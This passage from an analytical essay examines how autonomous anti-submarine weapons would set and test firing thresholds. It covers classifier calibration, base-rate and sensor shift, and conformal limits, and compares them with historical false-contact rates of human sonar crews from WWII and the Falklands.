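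Testers can also underestimate the error rate if they choose the threshold and measure its errors on the same data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated this common practice. They allowed an error rate of 5% among accepted cases, picked the most permissive threshold that met it on 200 examples, and then tested that threshold on 5,000 new ones. The error rate on the new examples exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of simulated trials, depending on how common the errors were. Stricter statistical methods avoided this, but they need more clean data because they correct for the search through many thresholds. Under their settings, even a perfect detector needed 149 accepted examples in a row without an error before the best method could certify a 5% error rate. The figure of 12,000 trials likewise applies only if the navy fixes the threshold before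 the test starts.

### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a contact is a permitted target, *F* the loss from a wrongful attack and *M* the loss from sparing a real target. On average, attacking costs (1 − *p*)*F* and holding fire costs *pM*. Attacking is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a wrongful attack and a spared target are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

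Flores and colleagues use an equivalent formula for medical decisions, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for language models. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. This penalty is the ratio *F*/*M*, and it equals 9 when *t* = 0.9.

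The formula is perhaps most useful for working out what judgement a given threshold implies. A navy that picks 0.95 because it is a familiar round number has in effect decided that a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as letting an enemy submarine go. At 0.99 the ratio is 99 and at 0.999 it is 999, so small differences near the top of the scale imply large differences in judgement. Few people could say confidently whether sinking a neutral submarine is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as missing an enemy one, but that is easier to debate than whether the threshold should be 0.99 or 0.999.

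A single value of *F* also has to cover very different mistakes. Suppose that when a flagged contact is not a target, it is a whale or a rock 98% of the time and a neutral submarine 2% of the time. Suppose also that the harm from attacking a whale or rock is 0.1*M*, mostly from losing the torpedo, and the harm from sinking a neutral submarine is 1,000*M*. The average is then *F* ≈ 20*M*, nearly all of it from the neutral submarine, and the threshold is about 0.95. If neutral submarines make up 10% of the mistakes instead, *F* rises to about 100*M* and the threshold to 0.99. The right threshold therefore depends on what else is in the water. Where a mistake could sink a ballistic-missile submarine, *F* could be so large that no achievable score would justify an attack, and a flat prohibition makes more sense than a threshold.

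Engineers can estimate *p*, but they have no special authority over *F* and *M*, which are judgements about lives, ships and the risk of war. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but consider this impractical for chatbots because the harms vary with the application and the user. This objection is weaker for a weapon, which has a much narrower use. A fleet commander probably knows *M* best, since it depends on which ships the enemy submarine could reach. The harm counted in *F* falls largely on others, such as a neutral crew or a government that finds itself with a second enemy. This is a reason for ministers to set a threshold that commanders may raise but not lower. If nobody sets one deliberately, the weapon will use the manufacturer's default.

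The two losses change with the political situation. In peacetime there are normally no permitted targets, so *p* is zero whatever the submarine sounds like, and no threshold should allow an attack. In a crisis, *F* is enormous because a wrongful attack might start the war that both governments are trying to avoid, while *M* is modest because the submarine may have no orders to attack anyone. Even an attack on the intended submarine might start the war. Once war has begun, *M* rises steeply because a spared submarine may sink a troopship the next day. A weapon that stays at sea for months can pass through all three situations with its original threshold, unless it receives a message changing it.

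*M* also varies with place, and is lower far from the ships under protection because, as Phillips explains, defenders there will probably get another chance at a submarine they miss. As an example of defending carriers at close range, he cites the Falklands War of 1982, in which, by his count, the Royal Navy fired all 200 of its torpedoes in four weeks and hit no submarine. Under the formula, firing so readily was more reasonable than it sounds, because losing a carrier could have lost Britain the war, while British submarines were nowhere near the carriers, so a false alarm usually wasted a torpedo and perhaps killed a whale. If *M* is ten times *F*, the threshold is only 0.09. An armed UUV patrolling a distant strait is in nearly the opposite position, and should have a much higher threshold than a helicopter defending a carrier with the same classifier.

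The derivation simplifies the choice to attacking now or sparing the target for good, but a weapon can often wait and listen for longer, or refer the contact to a person. Either option reduces the expected loss from holding fire and so raises the threshold for attacking at once. Some people would also reject weighing a neutral crew against a military advantage. The law has its own standard of certainty, which a calculation of expected losses can't override.

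### When targets become rarer

Calibration holds for a particular base rate. Suppose engineers calibrated a classifier where 1 contact in 200 was a target, but now only 1 in 20,000 is, perhaps because the enemy has withdrawn most of its submarines or the UUV has moved to a busy fishing ground. The classifier gives a contact a score of 0.95.

The correction is easiest to calculate in odds. A base rate of 1 in 200 means odds of 1 to 199, and a probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the sound of the contact must have multiplied the odds by 19 × 199 = 3,781. In the new waters, the starting odds are 1 to 19,999. Multiplying them by 3,781 gives odds of about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of about 16%. The recording is just as good and the classifier has not malfunctioned, but the chance that an attack would be wrongful has risen from 5% to about 84%. To be 95% sure in the new waters, the weapon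 would need a score of about 0.9995 on the old scale.

This correction works under label shift, which *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) defines as a change in how common each class is while the appearance of each class stays the same. Here that means submarines and trawlers still sound as they did, and only their proportions have changed. The correction also requires the new base rate, which software can estimate from unlabelled data by finding the proportions that best explain the scores it has been giving. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), such estimates got worse as the model's calibration worsened, but they still came much closer to the truth than making no correction.

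A lone weapon could hardly use the method for targets this rare. Among 800 contacts at a rate of 1 in 20,000, the expected number of targets is 0.04, so the weapon would almost certainly encounter none, and its contacts would not be enough to distinguish that rate from one several times higher. Intelligence staff ashore would have to estimate the rate, which they may get wrong, and send it to the weapon. In the extreme case of a ceasefire, the base rate drops to zero overnight and every high score after that is an error.

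### When the sea sounds different

Submarines and harmless vessels may also start to sound different because of a new hydrophone, a storm or a change in water temperature. Simply multiplying the odds can't correct the confidence for this kind of change. The usual calibration methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the ones used for calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that a change in the inputs breaks this assumption and makes it hard for these methods to calibrate confidence.

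An experimental US Air Force program for recognizing targets failed in this way in 2021. It had worked on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the program was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident that it was right. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore have stopped few of its mistakes. Simpson blamed the training data. Maven, another American targeting system, correctly identified about 60% of objects overall but fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon figures from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. A drop in accuracy is tolerable if confidence drops with it, because the weapon then holds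 fire, but in Simpson's example confidence stayed high.

Some methods help keep a classifier's confidence calibrated when conditions change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight kinds of image, including X-rays and wildlife photographs, and tested them on images from other hospitals, cameras and places. Classifiers built on large pretrained models stayed better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging the answers of several classifiers also helped. For a single classifier, mixing some unrelated pictures into the calibration data helped. But methods designed for changed conditions did not necessarily beat simpler ones, and better calibration in the new conditions often meant worse calibration in the old. A navy might accept that trade-off for a UUV that moves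 between areas but not for a mine that stays in one well-studied strait. The study used images, so it offers only indirect evidence about sonar.

Sounds unlike anything in the training data are harder still. A classifier learns to separate the classes it was trained on, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane shares a feature that distinguishes the two. In one experiment they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to try to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. Given one picture of a dog and one from a familiar class, the method would rank the dog as less familiar only 54% of the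 time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

A low score means that the classifier can't decide between the classes it knows. A new research vehicle or an unfamiliar neutral submarine may closely resemble one of those classes and get a high score. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, found a similar problem under water. They tested whether classifiers of ship noise could name familiar types of ship while rejecting unfamiliar types and plain background noise. On a scale of 0 to 100 that rewards doing both, rejecting clips by simple confidence score scored about 14, while their own method, which adjusts to changing conditions as it runs, scored 57. They also found that a fixed threshold could not keep up with changes in sea state, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on one. An adjustable threshold might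 help, but the officer would then be approving a procedure for choosing thresholds instead of a fixed number such as 0.99.

### Repeated looks and identical weapons

A weapon that hears a contact for several minutes can score it many times. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts each time, and the errors are independent, requiring three flags in a row cuts the error rate to one in a million. But a trawler whose engine sounds like a submarine's will sound like one all three times, so the true rate may stay close to 1%. Hu and colleagues note that sixteen consecutive five-second clips often come from a single ship. Some methods they tested relied on each batch of clips containing a mix of ships. Those methods' accuracy on familiar types fell from about 72% to 42% when the clips arrived in the order they were recorded.

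Extra looks can increase the risk of attacking a harmless contact. If the weapon rescores a contact every five seconds and fires the first time the score passes the threshold, it has sixteen chances to make a mistake in 80 seconds. If each look has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing a harmless contact, the weapon would attack about 15% of harmless contacts. Testers should therefore measure the error rate per contact over the whole encounter, using the same firing rule that the weapon will use at sea.

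Identical weapons make the same mistakes. A classifier that makes one error in 4,000 contacts might have a tiny chance of misjudging any vessel, or it might always misjudge one type of fishing boat that makes up one in 4,000 contacts. The average error rate is the same, but in the second case a fleet of twenty such boats crossing a minefield could lose several in one night, because every mine carries the same software. Human crews make mistakes too, but different crews don't all make the same one. Buying more copies of the weapon, or having two of them confirm each other's classification, doesn't correct an error they share.

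Zhou and Wang found errors bunched like this in detectors that listen for faulty machines. They set thresholds using some types of machine and tested those thresholds on others. With one detector, the error rate exceeded its limit in 63% of the runs that included valves, the hardest type, and in none of the others. An overall success rate would have hidden this, so testers of a weapon would need to report errors separately for each type of vessel, including the rare ones.

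### Classifiers that can abstain

Statisticians use the term "selective classifier" for a system that answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise declines. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 described the trade-off between errors and refusals when each refusal carries an explicit penalty. For a weapon, declining means holding fire, and the penalty is *M*.

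A navy's threshold would change between crisis and war, and some recent work tries to make systems respond properly to such changes during use. This is simple if the software produces a calibrated score, because the operator only has to change the threshold. It is harder for language models, which may not produce a usable score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method that lets a model decide whether to answer or abstain according to the confidence level stated in the request. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed to produce different behaviour at different levels.

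Other researchers want a guarantee that errors will stay below a chosen limit. The main approach, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from a sample of labelled cases and needs no assumptions about how the classifier works. But the labelled cases and the future ones must be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the data which group a case belonged to. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) states that the standard guarantees hold only if the cases are exchangeable or the change between the two groups is known exactly. A navy that sets its threshold using data from its own waters and fights in someone else's meets neither condition. In practice engineers have to estimate the change, and the limits that Lou and Luo derive for the resulting risk widen with the error in that estimate.

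Mathematics limits how much better software can do about this. In *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, Doula (2026) considers a system that may answer with a set of labels and must include the correct one 95% of the time under new conditions. If the system has no labelled examples from those conditions and makes no further assumptions, then in the worst case its answers must contain, on average, at least 95% of all possible labels. With two labels, "target" and "not a target", that means at least 1.9 labels per answer. The system would almost always have to answer "either", which a weapon can't act on.

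Doula gets around the limit by recording the same events with the old and new sensors, so that labels can carry over from one to the other, and by adding an assumption about how the remaining differences behave. This could work when a navy replaces a hydrophone and both versions can record the same passing ships. It would not help with an enemy submarine that nobody has recorded.

Guarantees can also fail when only the mixture of cases changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds set to limit the average error over all questions. When the mixture shifted towards harder questions, the error exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group of questions kept errors at or near the limit, but the system answered fewer questions. In a related comparison, the share it answered fell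 from 85% with one overall threshold to 48% with separate ones for each subject and level of difficulty. The equivalent at sea would be separate thresholds for different waters, seasons and types of vessel, each with its own labelled test data.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), reviewing earlier theory, explains that when conditions may change arbitrarily, any guarantee must either assume something about the change or allow the system to decline some cases. Zhou and Wang tested certified thresholds on groups absent from the calibration data and found that the error rate exceeded its limit in 9% to 30% of simulated trials. They then calculated a threshold for each known group and used the strictest one everywhere. For a 10% error limit, this cut the failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but the share of cases the system accepted fell from 62% to 2%. A navy that insisted on similar caution in unfamiliar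 waters might have a weapon that almost never fires, and its commanders would be under pressure to lower the threshold.

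## How often people and machines mistake other things for submarines

A weapon with a very cautious threshold will look worse to a commander than the crews it replaces, so arguments about thresholds soon become comparisons with human crews, who have set a low standard. Since at least 1939, sonar crews have attacked whales, wrecks and disturbed water, often knowing the contact was doubtful, because a submarine they ignored might sink them. Some machines score very well in published tests, but those tests leave out the hardest part of the job.

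### The Second World War

The best wartime figures come from practice attacks. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) collects the work of a group of scientists who studied submarine hunting for the US Navy. Its chapter *Attacks by Surface Craft* covers 1,518 practice attacks on friendly submarines with Hedgehog and Mousetrap, two weapons that threw small explosive charges ahead of a ship. In 370 of these attacks (24%), the crew aimed at something other than the submarine. The rate ranged from 12% for Mousetrap attacks at San Diego to 31% for Mousetrap attacks at Key West, which made up more than half of all the attacks. Excluding the Key West group, the rate was 16%.

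Sonar picked up echoes from the submarine's wake, ships' wakes, water churned up by earlier explosions and, in shallow water, the seabed. The chapter says that a good operator seldom mistook these echoes for a submarine but that an inexperienced one easily could.

These crews also knew that a real submarine was close by. Wartime escorts usually didn't, and when submarines are rarer, a larger share of attacks will hit something else. The report's opening chapter, *Submarines in World War I*, continues into 1940 and says that the British were using many depth charges on wrecks, whales and other false contacts, but it gives no count.

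Nobody can work out a reliable rate for combat, because analysts often couldn't tell whether a submarine had been there. A committee graded each incident from A (known sunk) to J (insufficient evidence to assess). Grade H meant the presence of a submarine was uncertain, and grade I meant the target was something else. Analysts usually left out grades H, I and J when they calculated how well weapons worked, although they believed a submarine had been present in a considerable number of the H cases. Historical success rates therefore tend to be too high. For example, the 5.4% success rate for British depth-charge attacks in the first half of 1943 excludes attacks analysts thought had no chance of working, such as those on wakes and bubbles.

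The Allied committees did at least judge sinkings well, and their total of known and probable sinkings came close to the enemy's actual losses. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, Japan counted 468 certain sinkings of American submarines. At most 41 were lost to enemy action. The Americans kept silent about their submarines' operations, so nothing corrected the error. A classifier trained on a navy's own attack records would learn from its assessors' judgments, including the wrong ones.

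### How operators judge a contact

Three decades later, false contacts were still the most frequent occurrence in most kinds of submarine hunt by surface ships, according to Wylie and Mackie (1972) in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*. For this study, sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research, they asked 99 officers and 119 sonar operators from 20 destroyers to rank 17 imagined situations in peace and war. The respondents largely agreed on when missing a submarine would be worst, but not on when a false contact would be. 55% ranked false contacts as most harmful in the wartime situations, 28% ranked them as least harmful there, and 17% followed no pattern.

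The crews shared an idea of the threshold formula's *M*, the loss from sparing a real target, but not of its *F*, the loss from a wrongful attack. A navy therefore can't find a value for *F* by copying what its crews already do.

Wylie and Mackie then ran an experiment with 18 experienced operators, who watched a simulated sonar display for three hours and reported anything they would have reported aboard ship. Of the 72 short sequences, 48 contained an artificial target and 24 contained only noise. The operators saw the same sequences the next week, but this time a uniformed commander told them, falsely, that the material was recent data needed to assess the threat from Soviet submarines.

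The operators did much better in the second week. For one type of sonar signal, their false reports fell by 50% and correct reports by only 4%. For the other type, false reports fell by 31% while correct reports rose by 20%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone did the casual session first. The commander's speech probably helped too, but crews don't get such speeches in the third week of an uneventful patrol.

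The operators also graded the quality of each contact. For the first type of signal, 74% of the contacts they called "good" were real targets in the first week and 94% in the second, though the operators and the display were the same. Human labels such as PROBSUB need calibrating as much as a machine's scores do, and a navy can't recalibrate an operator whose alertness varies from week to week. Both percentages are also higher than they would be at sea, because two in three sequences on the display contained a target, far more than a crew would meet there.

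### The Falklands War

The Royal Navy specialised in hunting submarines when it sent a force to the Falklands in 1982. Argentina had only two submarines fit for operations. British helicopters caught one, the *Santa Fe*, on the surface on 25 April and damaged it so badly that its crew ran it aground. The other, the *San Luis*, patrolled for more than a month, and the British never hit it.

*A Guerra Antissubmarino na Guerra das Malvinas (1982)*, Butke Júnior's 2025 thesis for Brazil's naval war college, reports that the Royal Navy used 31 torpedoes, 49 depth charges and 21 salvoes of anti-submarine mortar bombs to protect its ships. At three bombs per salvo, that is 143 weapons. Marian's forum post in *ASW and 1982 South Atlantic War* gives similar but unsourced figures of 27 torpedoes, 39 depth charges and 15 salvoes. Phillips's figure of 200 torpedoes looks far too high compared with either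 count. Marian also counts 314 contacts in 235 incidents. Only one Argentine submarine was at sea for most of the campaign, so most of those contacts must have been something else.

Butke Júnior describes several false alarms on 1 May alone. That morning the frigate HMS *Brilliant* left its position to investigate a persistent contact and fired two torpedoes, which exploded soon after launch. Helicopters then searched for a submarine's magnetic trace but found nothing, and the contact was probably a whale.

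At 12:45 the crews of two other frigates heard what they took for a torpedo, and all the ships began evasive manoeuvres. HMS *Plymouth*, ten nautical miles away, reported that it had positively identified a submarine, and a barrage of mortar bombs followed. A lookout on the aircraft carrier HMS *Invincible* then reported a periscope 2,000 yards away, and a helicopter dropped a torpedo on it. The British later reclassified that contact as not a submarine. The original "torpedo" was probably a decoy that one of their own ships was towing.

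The crews had good reason to be nervous, because the *San Luis* had fired a torpedo at British ships that morning. Harper reports in *Submarine Operations During the Falklands War*, a 1994 paper for the US Naval War College, that the British counterattack lasted 20 hours; Butke Júnior says the search lasted more than ten. Much of the counterattack missed by a wide margin. According to War on the Rocks' *Shallow Waters, Big Lessons* (2025), wrecks, abundant kelp and an uneven seabed added to the noise. The *San Luis* lay on the bottom at about 70 metres while, according to the same article, the British attacked suspected positions that were often based on false or ambiguous contacts.

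On 1 May, the human crews judged only partly independently of one another. Each report probably made the next crew more willing to believe a submarine was there, so a noise from a British decoy could lead to a positive identification ten miles away and a periscope sighting from a carrier. Independent judgment is the reason human crews are supposed to be safer than identical weapons, which can all make the same mistake.

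No one knows how many weapons hit whales. Baird Maritime, reviewing a book on the campaign, says most of the British effort seems to have gone into killing whales and destroying schools of fish or krill. That may be exaggerated, since some of the weapons were probably aimed near the *San Luis*. Argentina made the same kind of mistake on 8 May, when the *San Luis* fired a torpedo at what its crew believed was a submarine. The crew heard an explosion twelve minutes later, but Britain lost no submarine. Harper thinks the torpedo may have hit the seabed, and Butke Júnior suggests that the target was a whale or a rock.

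### Firing to find out

Crews sometimes attack a contact knowing that it may not be a submarine. *Attacks by Surface Craft* mentions "embarrassing" attacks, which convoy escorts made mainly to frighten a submarine's crew into breaking off their own attack. This might save a ship even if the depth charges missed, and they were wasted if no submarine was there.

Crews have also fired on suspicious contacts to classify them, dropping a depth charge or torpedo and watching the response. They took a contact that fled to be a hostile submarine, while one that stayed put was more likely to be a wreck or a rock. By the 1980s depth charges were becoming obsolete and homing torpedoes were too expensive to use this way, so the Italian company Whitehead developed the A200, a miniature homing torpedo, between 1987 and 1992. The basic version weighs about 12 kg, compared with about 1,700 kg for a Mk 48,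 and carries a 2.5 kg warhead. It was originally meant to help classify targets, but navies have since come to see it as a cheap weapon against midget submarines and other small craft. Germany and Norway adopted it in 1993.

This test separates moving objects from stationary ones. A whale or a neutral submarine would also flee from an explosion, and the submarine's captain might reasonably shoot back. The practice makes sense where every submarine in the area is an enemy and the alternative is to let one approach a convoy, but much less sense in a strait that several navies use.

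Comparing crews with machines is complicated because a crew that fires at a contact it considers 20% likely to be a submarine has not necessarily misjudged anything. The number of weapons the British wasted in the Falklands reflects their willingness to shoot as much as their ability to classify contacts. A machine that fires less often than a crew might just have a higher threshold for firing. To show that the machine classifies better, a navy would have to give both the same contacts and record how likely each rated them to be submarines.

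### Classifying ships by their sound

Almost all the public experiments on machine classification use recordings of surface ships. Researchers cut hydrophone recordings into clips a few seconds long, turn each clip into an image of its frequencies over time, and train a neural network to identify the type of ship. They then test the network on recordings they did not use in training.

The results depend heavily on how researchers choose those recordings. Hashemi and colleagues, whose UniqueShip collection gave the earlier examples of inflated scores, ran the same kind of network on three collections. All three come from hydrophones in the Strait of Georgia, on Canada's Pacific coast. The table compares accuracy when the same ships could appear in both the training and test recordings with accuracy when every test ship was new. The VTUAD figures are higher than the 82% and 35% given earlier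 because they come from a better method of turning sound into images.

| Collection | Classes | Vessels | Accuracy with shared ships | Accuracy with new ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 4 | 265 | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 5 | 93 | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip (balanced part) | 5 | 3,175 | 83% | 67% |

The classes are cargo ships, passenger ships, tugs and tankers. The last two collections add a fifth class, background noise with no ship nearby. Random guessing would score about 25% on DeepShip and 20% on the others.

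The drop on VTUAD is easy to explain because this version of the collection has recordings of only five tankers. Its makers cut the recordings into one-second clips and apparently split them at random between the training and test sets. For most test clips of a tanker, the training set will therefore contain clips recorded moments earlier or later in the same passage. Background noise has the same problem, because two clips from the same afternoon share the same rain and distant traffic. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also keep all background noise from one day in the same set.

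Scores from before 2025 are hard to use for this reason. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) found that almost no earlier work had disclosed which recordings it used for training and which for testing. The study published its own split, which put all clips from the same recording in the same set. On ShipsEar, a small Spanish collection, this left three recordings of fishing boats for training and one for testing, so the score for fishing boats depended on a single recording.

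Even the 67% on UniqueShip comes from favourable conditions. Each clip contains one ship, within two kilometres of a hydrophone about 100 metres down, whereas a weapon at sea may have to pick out a faint vessel several kilometres away among louder ones. But the network classified each five-second clip separately, and a weapon that listened for longer might do better.

To find out what made a clip hard to classify, Hashemi and colleagues also trained a second program to predict the network's mistakes from facts about the ship and the recording, without the sound. The ship's identity and fixed characteristics predicted mistakes far better than its distance did. This supports the concern that errors can cluster on particular vessels, so that every mine in a field misjudges the same fishing boats.

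Researchers have studied how classifiers handle new ships more than how they handle new seasons or places. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) divided DeepShip by date, training on recordings up to November 2017 and testing on later ones. This is closer to how a navy would use a classifier, but almost 60% of the test clips came from ships not in the training data, so a poor score could reflect the new ships, the new season or both. UniqueShip's recordings span seven years but all come from one strait.

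*Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) gives the clearest sign that a change of place would matter, although it tested a different task, which was whether a network could recognise the same ship in different recordings. When the researchers mixed ShipsEar with recordings from another collection, IARA, the network scored 0.857 on ShipsEar, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the effect of the recording set-up lowered this score by about 0.30. The network had partly learned to detect similarities that came from the ShipsEar recordings' shared site and equipment. A classifier for submarines could make the same mistake if a navy had recorded most enemy submarines in one sea and most harmless traffic in another.

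These accuracy figures can't be converted into a rate of wrongful attacks. Mistaking a tug for a tanker would do no harm, because a weapon should spare both. A network that often confuses types of merchant ship might still be good at telling them from a submarine. The experiments show how easily a test can overstate performance, so a maker's score for a weapon deserves suspicion until the maker explains how it separated the vessels used for training from those used for testing.

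### Two Chinese studies from 2025

Two Chinese studies reported much higher figures for submarines themselves. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (Chen, 2025) describes an August 2025 paper by Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. Their system combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors, radar and measurements of the water, and decides how to search. Chen reports that it could leave a submarine only a 5% chance of escaping detection and attack.

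DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located the target about 95% of the time in computer simulations. In a simulation, the designers decide how sound travels, how the submarine behaves and what else is in the water. A good result shows that the search plan works if the real sea resembles the simulated one. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could help people hunt submarines but would be difficult to put into practice because the underwater environment is complex. He considered a fully networked system an optimistic goal for now, because submarines and the means of detecting them are in a constant arms race.

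The 95% is also the share of submarines that the system detects, so it does not show how often the system would mistake a whale for a submarine or whether it could tell a Chinese submarine from an American one. DW also reports that the system turns its data into simple recommendations for military personnel, which suggests that its designers expect a person to decide whether to attack.

The second study is closer to classification. In April 2025, researchers from the Chinese navy's armament department and the China State Shipbuilding Corporation described a network for fast torpedoes that distinguishes submarines from decoys. Asianet Newsable's *AI breakthrough helps China detect real submarines* (2025) reports 92.2% accuracy in "real-time torpedo conditions". Against the most advanced fake signals, accuracy rose from 61.3% to over 80%. The 80% figure may be the better guide, since an enemy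 would presumably use good decoys.

The researchers started with data from torpedo test ranges and used simulation and a generative network, which produces artificial examples, to build a large collection of submarine and decoy sounds for training the classifier. This is a sensible way to cope with scarce recordings, but generated data can cause a version of the shared-ship problem. If the same generator produced the training and test decoys, the classifier may have learned patterns in the generator's output that a foreign navy's decoys may not share. Asianet Newsable reports no sea trial against a live submarine.

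The classifier also has a narrow task, which is to tell submarines from decoys. A score of 92.2% would be useful to a torpedo already chasing a contact. But a neutral submarine is a real submarine, so even a perfect score would lead the torpedo to it. The study proposes that the torpedo decide alone because it can't rely on communications, so whoever fires it has to establish the target's nationality beforehand.

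### A system that went to sea

A US Navy anti-torpedo system had to do automatically much of what a submarine-hunting weapon does. A sensor towed behind an aircraft carrier listened for torpedoes, classified the sounds it picked up and passed on targeting information. A small interceptor torpedo then homed in on the incoming one. The navy first installed the system in 2013 and eventually put prototypes on five carriers.

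The navy suspended the work in September 2018 and planned to remove the equipment from all five ships by the end of 2023. The War Zone's *The Navy Is Ripping Out Underperforming Anti-Torpedo Torpedoes From Its Supercarriers* (2019) draws on the annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office. The office found that the sensor had "some capability" to detect torpedoes and the interceptor had "some capability" to defeat them, but that the interceptor's reliability was uncertain and its lethality was untested.

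The sensor's false alarms were a persistent problem, and earlier reports described a high rate of them when many other ships were nearby, as they normally are around a carrier. The British frigate crews who thought they heard a torpedo on 1 May 1982 were also surrounded by their own side's noise, so people can make this mistake too. A torpedo running at speed should, if anything, be easier to recognise than a submarine trying to stay quiet.

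The testing was also weak. The testing office criticised the navy for trying the interceptor in highly scripted tests against modified American torpedoes, which were not meant to imitate any particular foreign weapon. The carriers deployed with sensors that could only listen, because the active sonar that might have reduced false alarms was still in testing. Three crews rarely put the sensor in the water during their cruises, so the navy collected little data on how it performed in real conditions. In 2018, five years after the first installation, the office still described the effect of false alarms as unknown.

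The navy had a strong interest in protecting its carriers and could test the system on several of them, but it still didn't learn how often the system was wrong. One failed programme doesn't show that the task is impossible, and classifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, but weapons that wait on the seabed for an enemy submarine will have fewer chances to be tested in real conditions.

### Whose submarine it is

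None of these public results measures how well a machine can tell a hostile submarine from a friendly or neutral one. This is almost inevitable given how researchers label their recordings. Hashemi and colleagues identify each ship by matching its sound with the radio signal that ships use to broadcast their identity and position. A submerged submarine sends no such signal, so this method can't label one. ShipsEar has classes for dredgers, mussel boats and ocean liners, but none for submarines. Navies keep their submarine recordings secret, so outsiders can't check the scores based on them.

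The task also differs from the one in the ship experiments. Several navies may operate the same class of submarine, such as the Kilo, so a classifier may have to recognise the individual boat. Memorising individual ships defeats the purpose of a test of ship types, but a navy that had recorded every Kilo in the region would want its classifier to memorise each boat.

The re-identification study is the nearest public evidence on whether this could work, and its results are mixed. The network matched some ships across separate passages on IARA, but on ShipsEar it rated recordings of the same vessel as slightly less alike, on average, than recordings of different vessels. The ShipsEar result rests on only 13 pairs, and most repeat recordings of a vessel came from a single port visit in which it arrived, waited and left within minutes. The network's wrong answers also had high similarity scores,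 from 0.80 to 0.92, within the range of its correct matches on IARA, so no threshold in that range would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

To test whether a classifier can recognise individual submarines, a navy would need several recordings of each boat, made months apart, at different speeds and in different waters. It can collect these for its own submarines and perhaps for those of close allies. Neutral navies have little reason to share such recordings, since any good enough to protect their submarines from a mistaken attack would also help someone hunt them.

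## Rules that forbid an attack whatever the confidence

Without recordings of neutral submarines, a navy can't count on its classifier to recognise one, so it needs protection that still works when the classifier is wrong. The proposed rule provides this through exclusion rules, which forbid an attack even on a contact with a score of 0.9999. Most can be stated in a short sentence, such as "no attacks north of this line" or "no attacks after 30 June".

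The weapon can apply limits on position, depth and elapsed time without identifying the contact, because it can measure all three. To apply a ban on attacking friendly, neutral or ballistic-missile submarines, it has to identify the contact, and it can do that only with its classifier. If the classifier mistakes a protected submarine for a permitted target, the ban will not prevent the attack.

### Bans that rely on the classifier

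In software, the rule "never attack a neutral submarine" is less strict than "never attack outside this area", although they sound equally strict. It has to be written as something like "hold fire if the probability that the contact is a neutral submarine exceeds *c*", and somebody has to choose *c*.

If a classifier gives a contact a 96% chance of being a permitted target, at most 4% remains for neutral submarines, friendly submarines, whales and everything else. In general, the probability of a neutral submarine can't exceed 1 − *s*. A weapon with a threshold of 0.95 therefore never attacks a contact that it rates as more than 5% likely to be neutral, even without a rule about neutrals. The ban is a second threshold, and it has an effect only if *c* is lower than 1 − *t*.

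A navy could set *c* at 0.1%, but the classifier would then have to estimate very small probabilities accurately. To check this, by the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 contacts that the classifier had cleared at this level in the waters where the weapon will operate, with no neutral submarine among them.

Even that ban blocks only attacks about which the classifier already has doubts. It would not have saved the neutral submarine in the imagined strait, because the classifier matched the submarine's sound to a class that the enemy operates and so would have put almost no probability on "neutral".

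A broader ban on attacking any class of submarine that a neutral navy also operates would work better. It would have spared the neutral boat, but it would also have spared every enemy boat of the same class. It still depends on the classifier identifying the class correctly.

In 1945, the US Navy applied an identity rule in Pacific "joint zones", which American submarines and surface ships shared. Neither could attack a contact without first confirming that it was hostile. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-051-1* recounts that the submarine Guardfish spent the night of 23 January tracking a contact in one of these zones. Its captain knew the rule and asked headquarters whether any friendly vessels were nearby. Headquarters first warned that the contact might be American, but later replied that there were no friendly vessels in the area. Headquarters did not know that the salvage ship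 Extractor had received a garbled version of its order to return to Guam and had sailed on.

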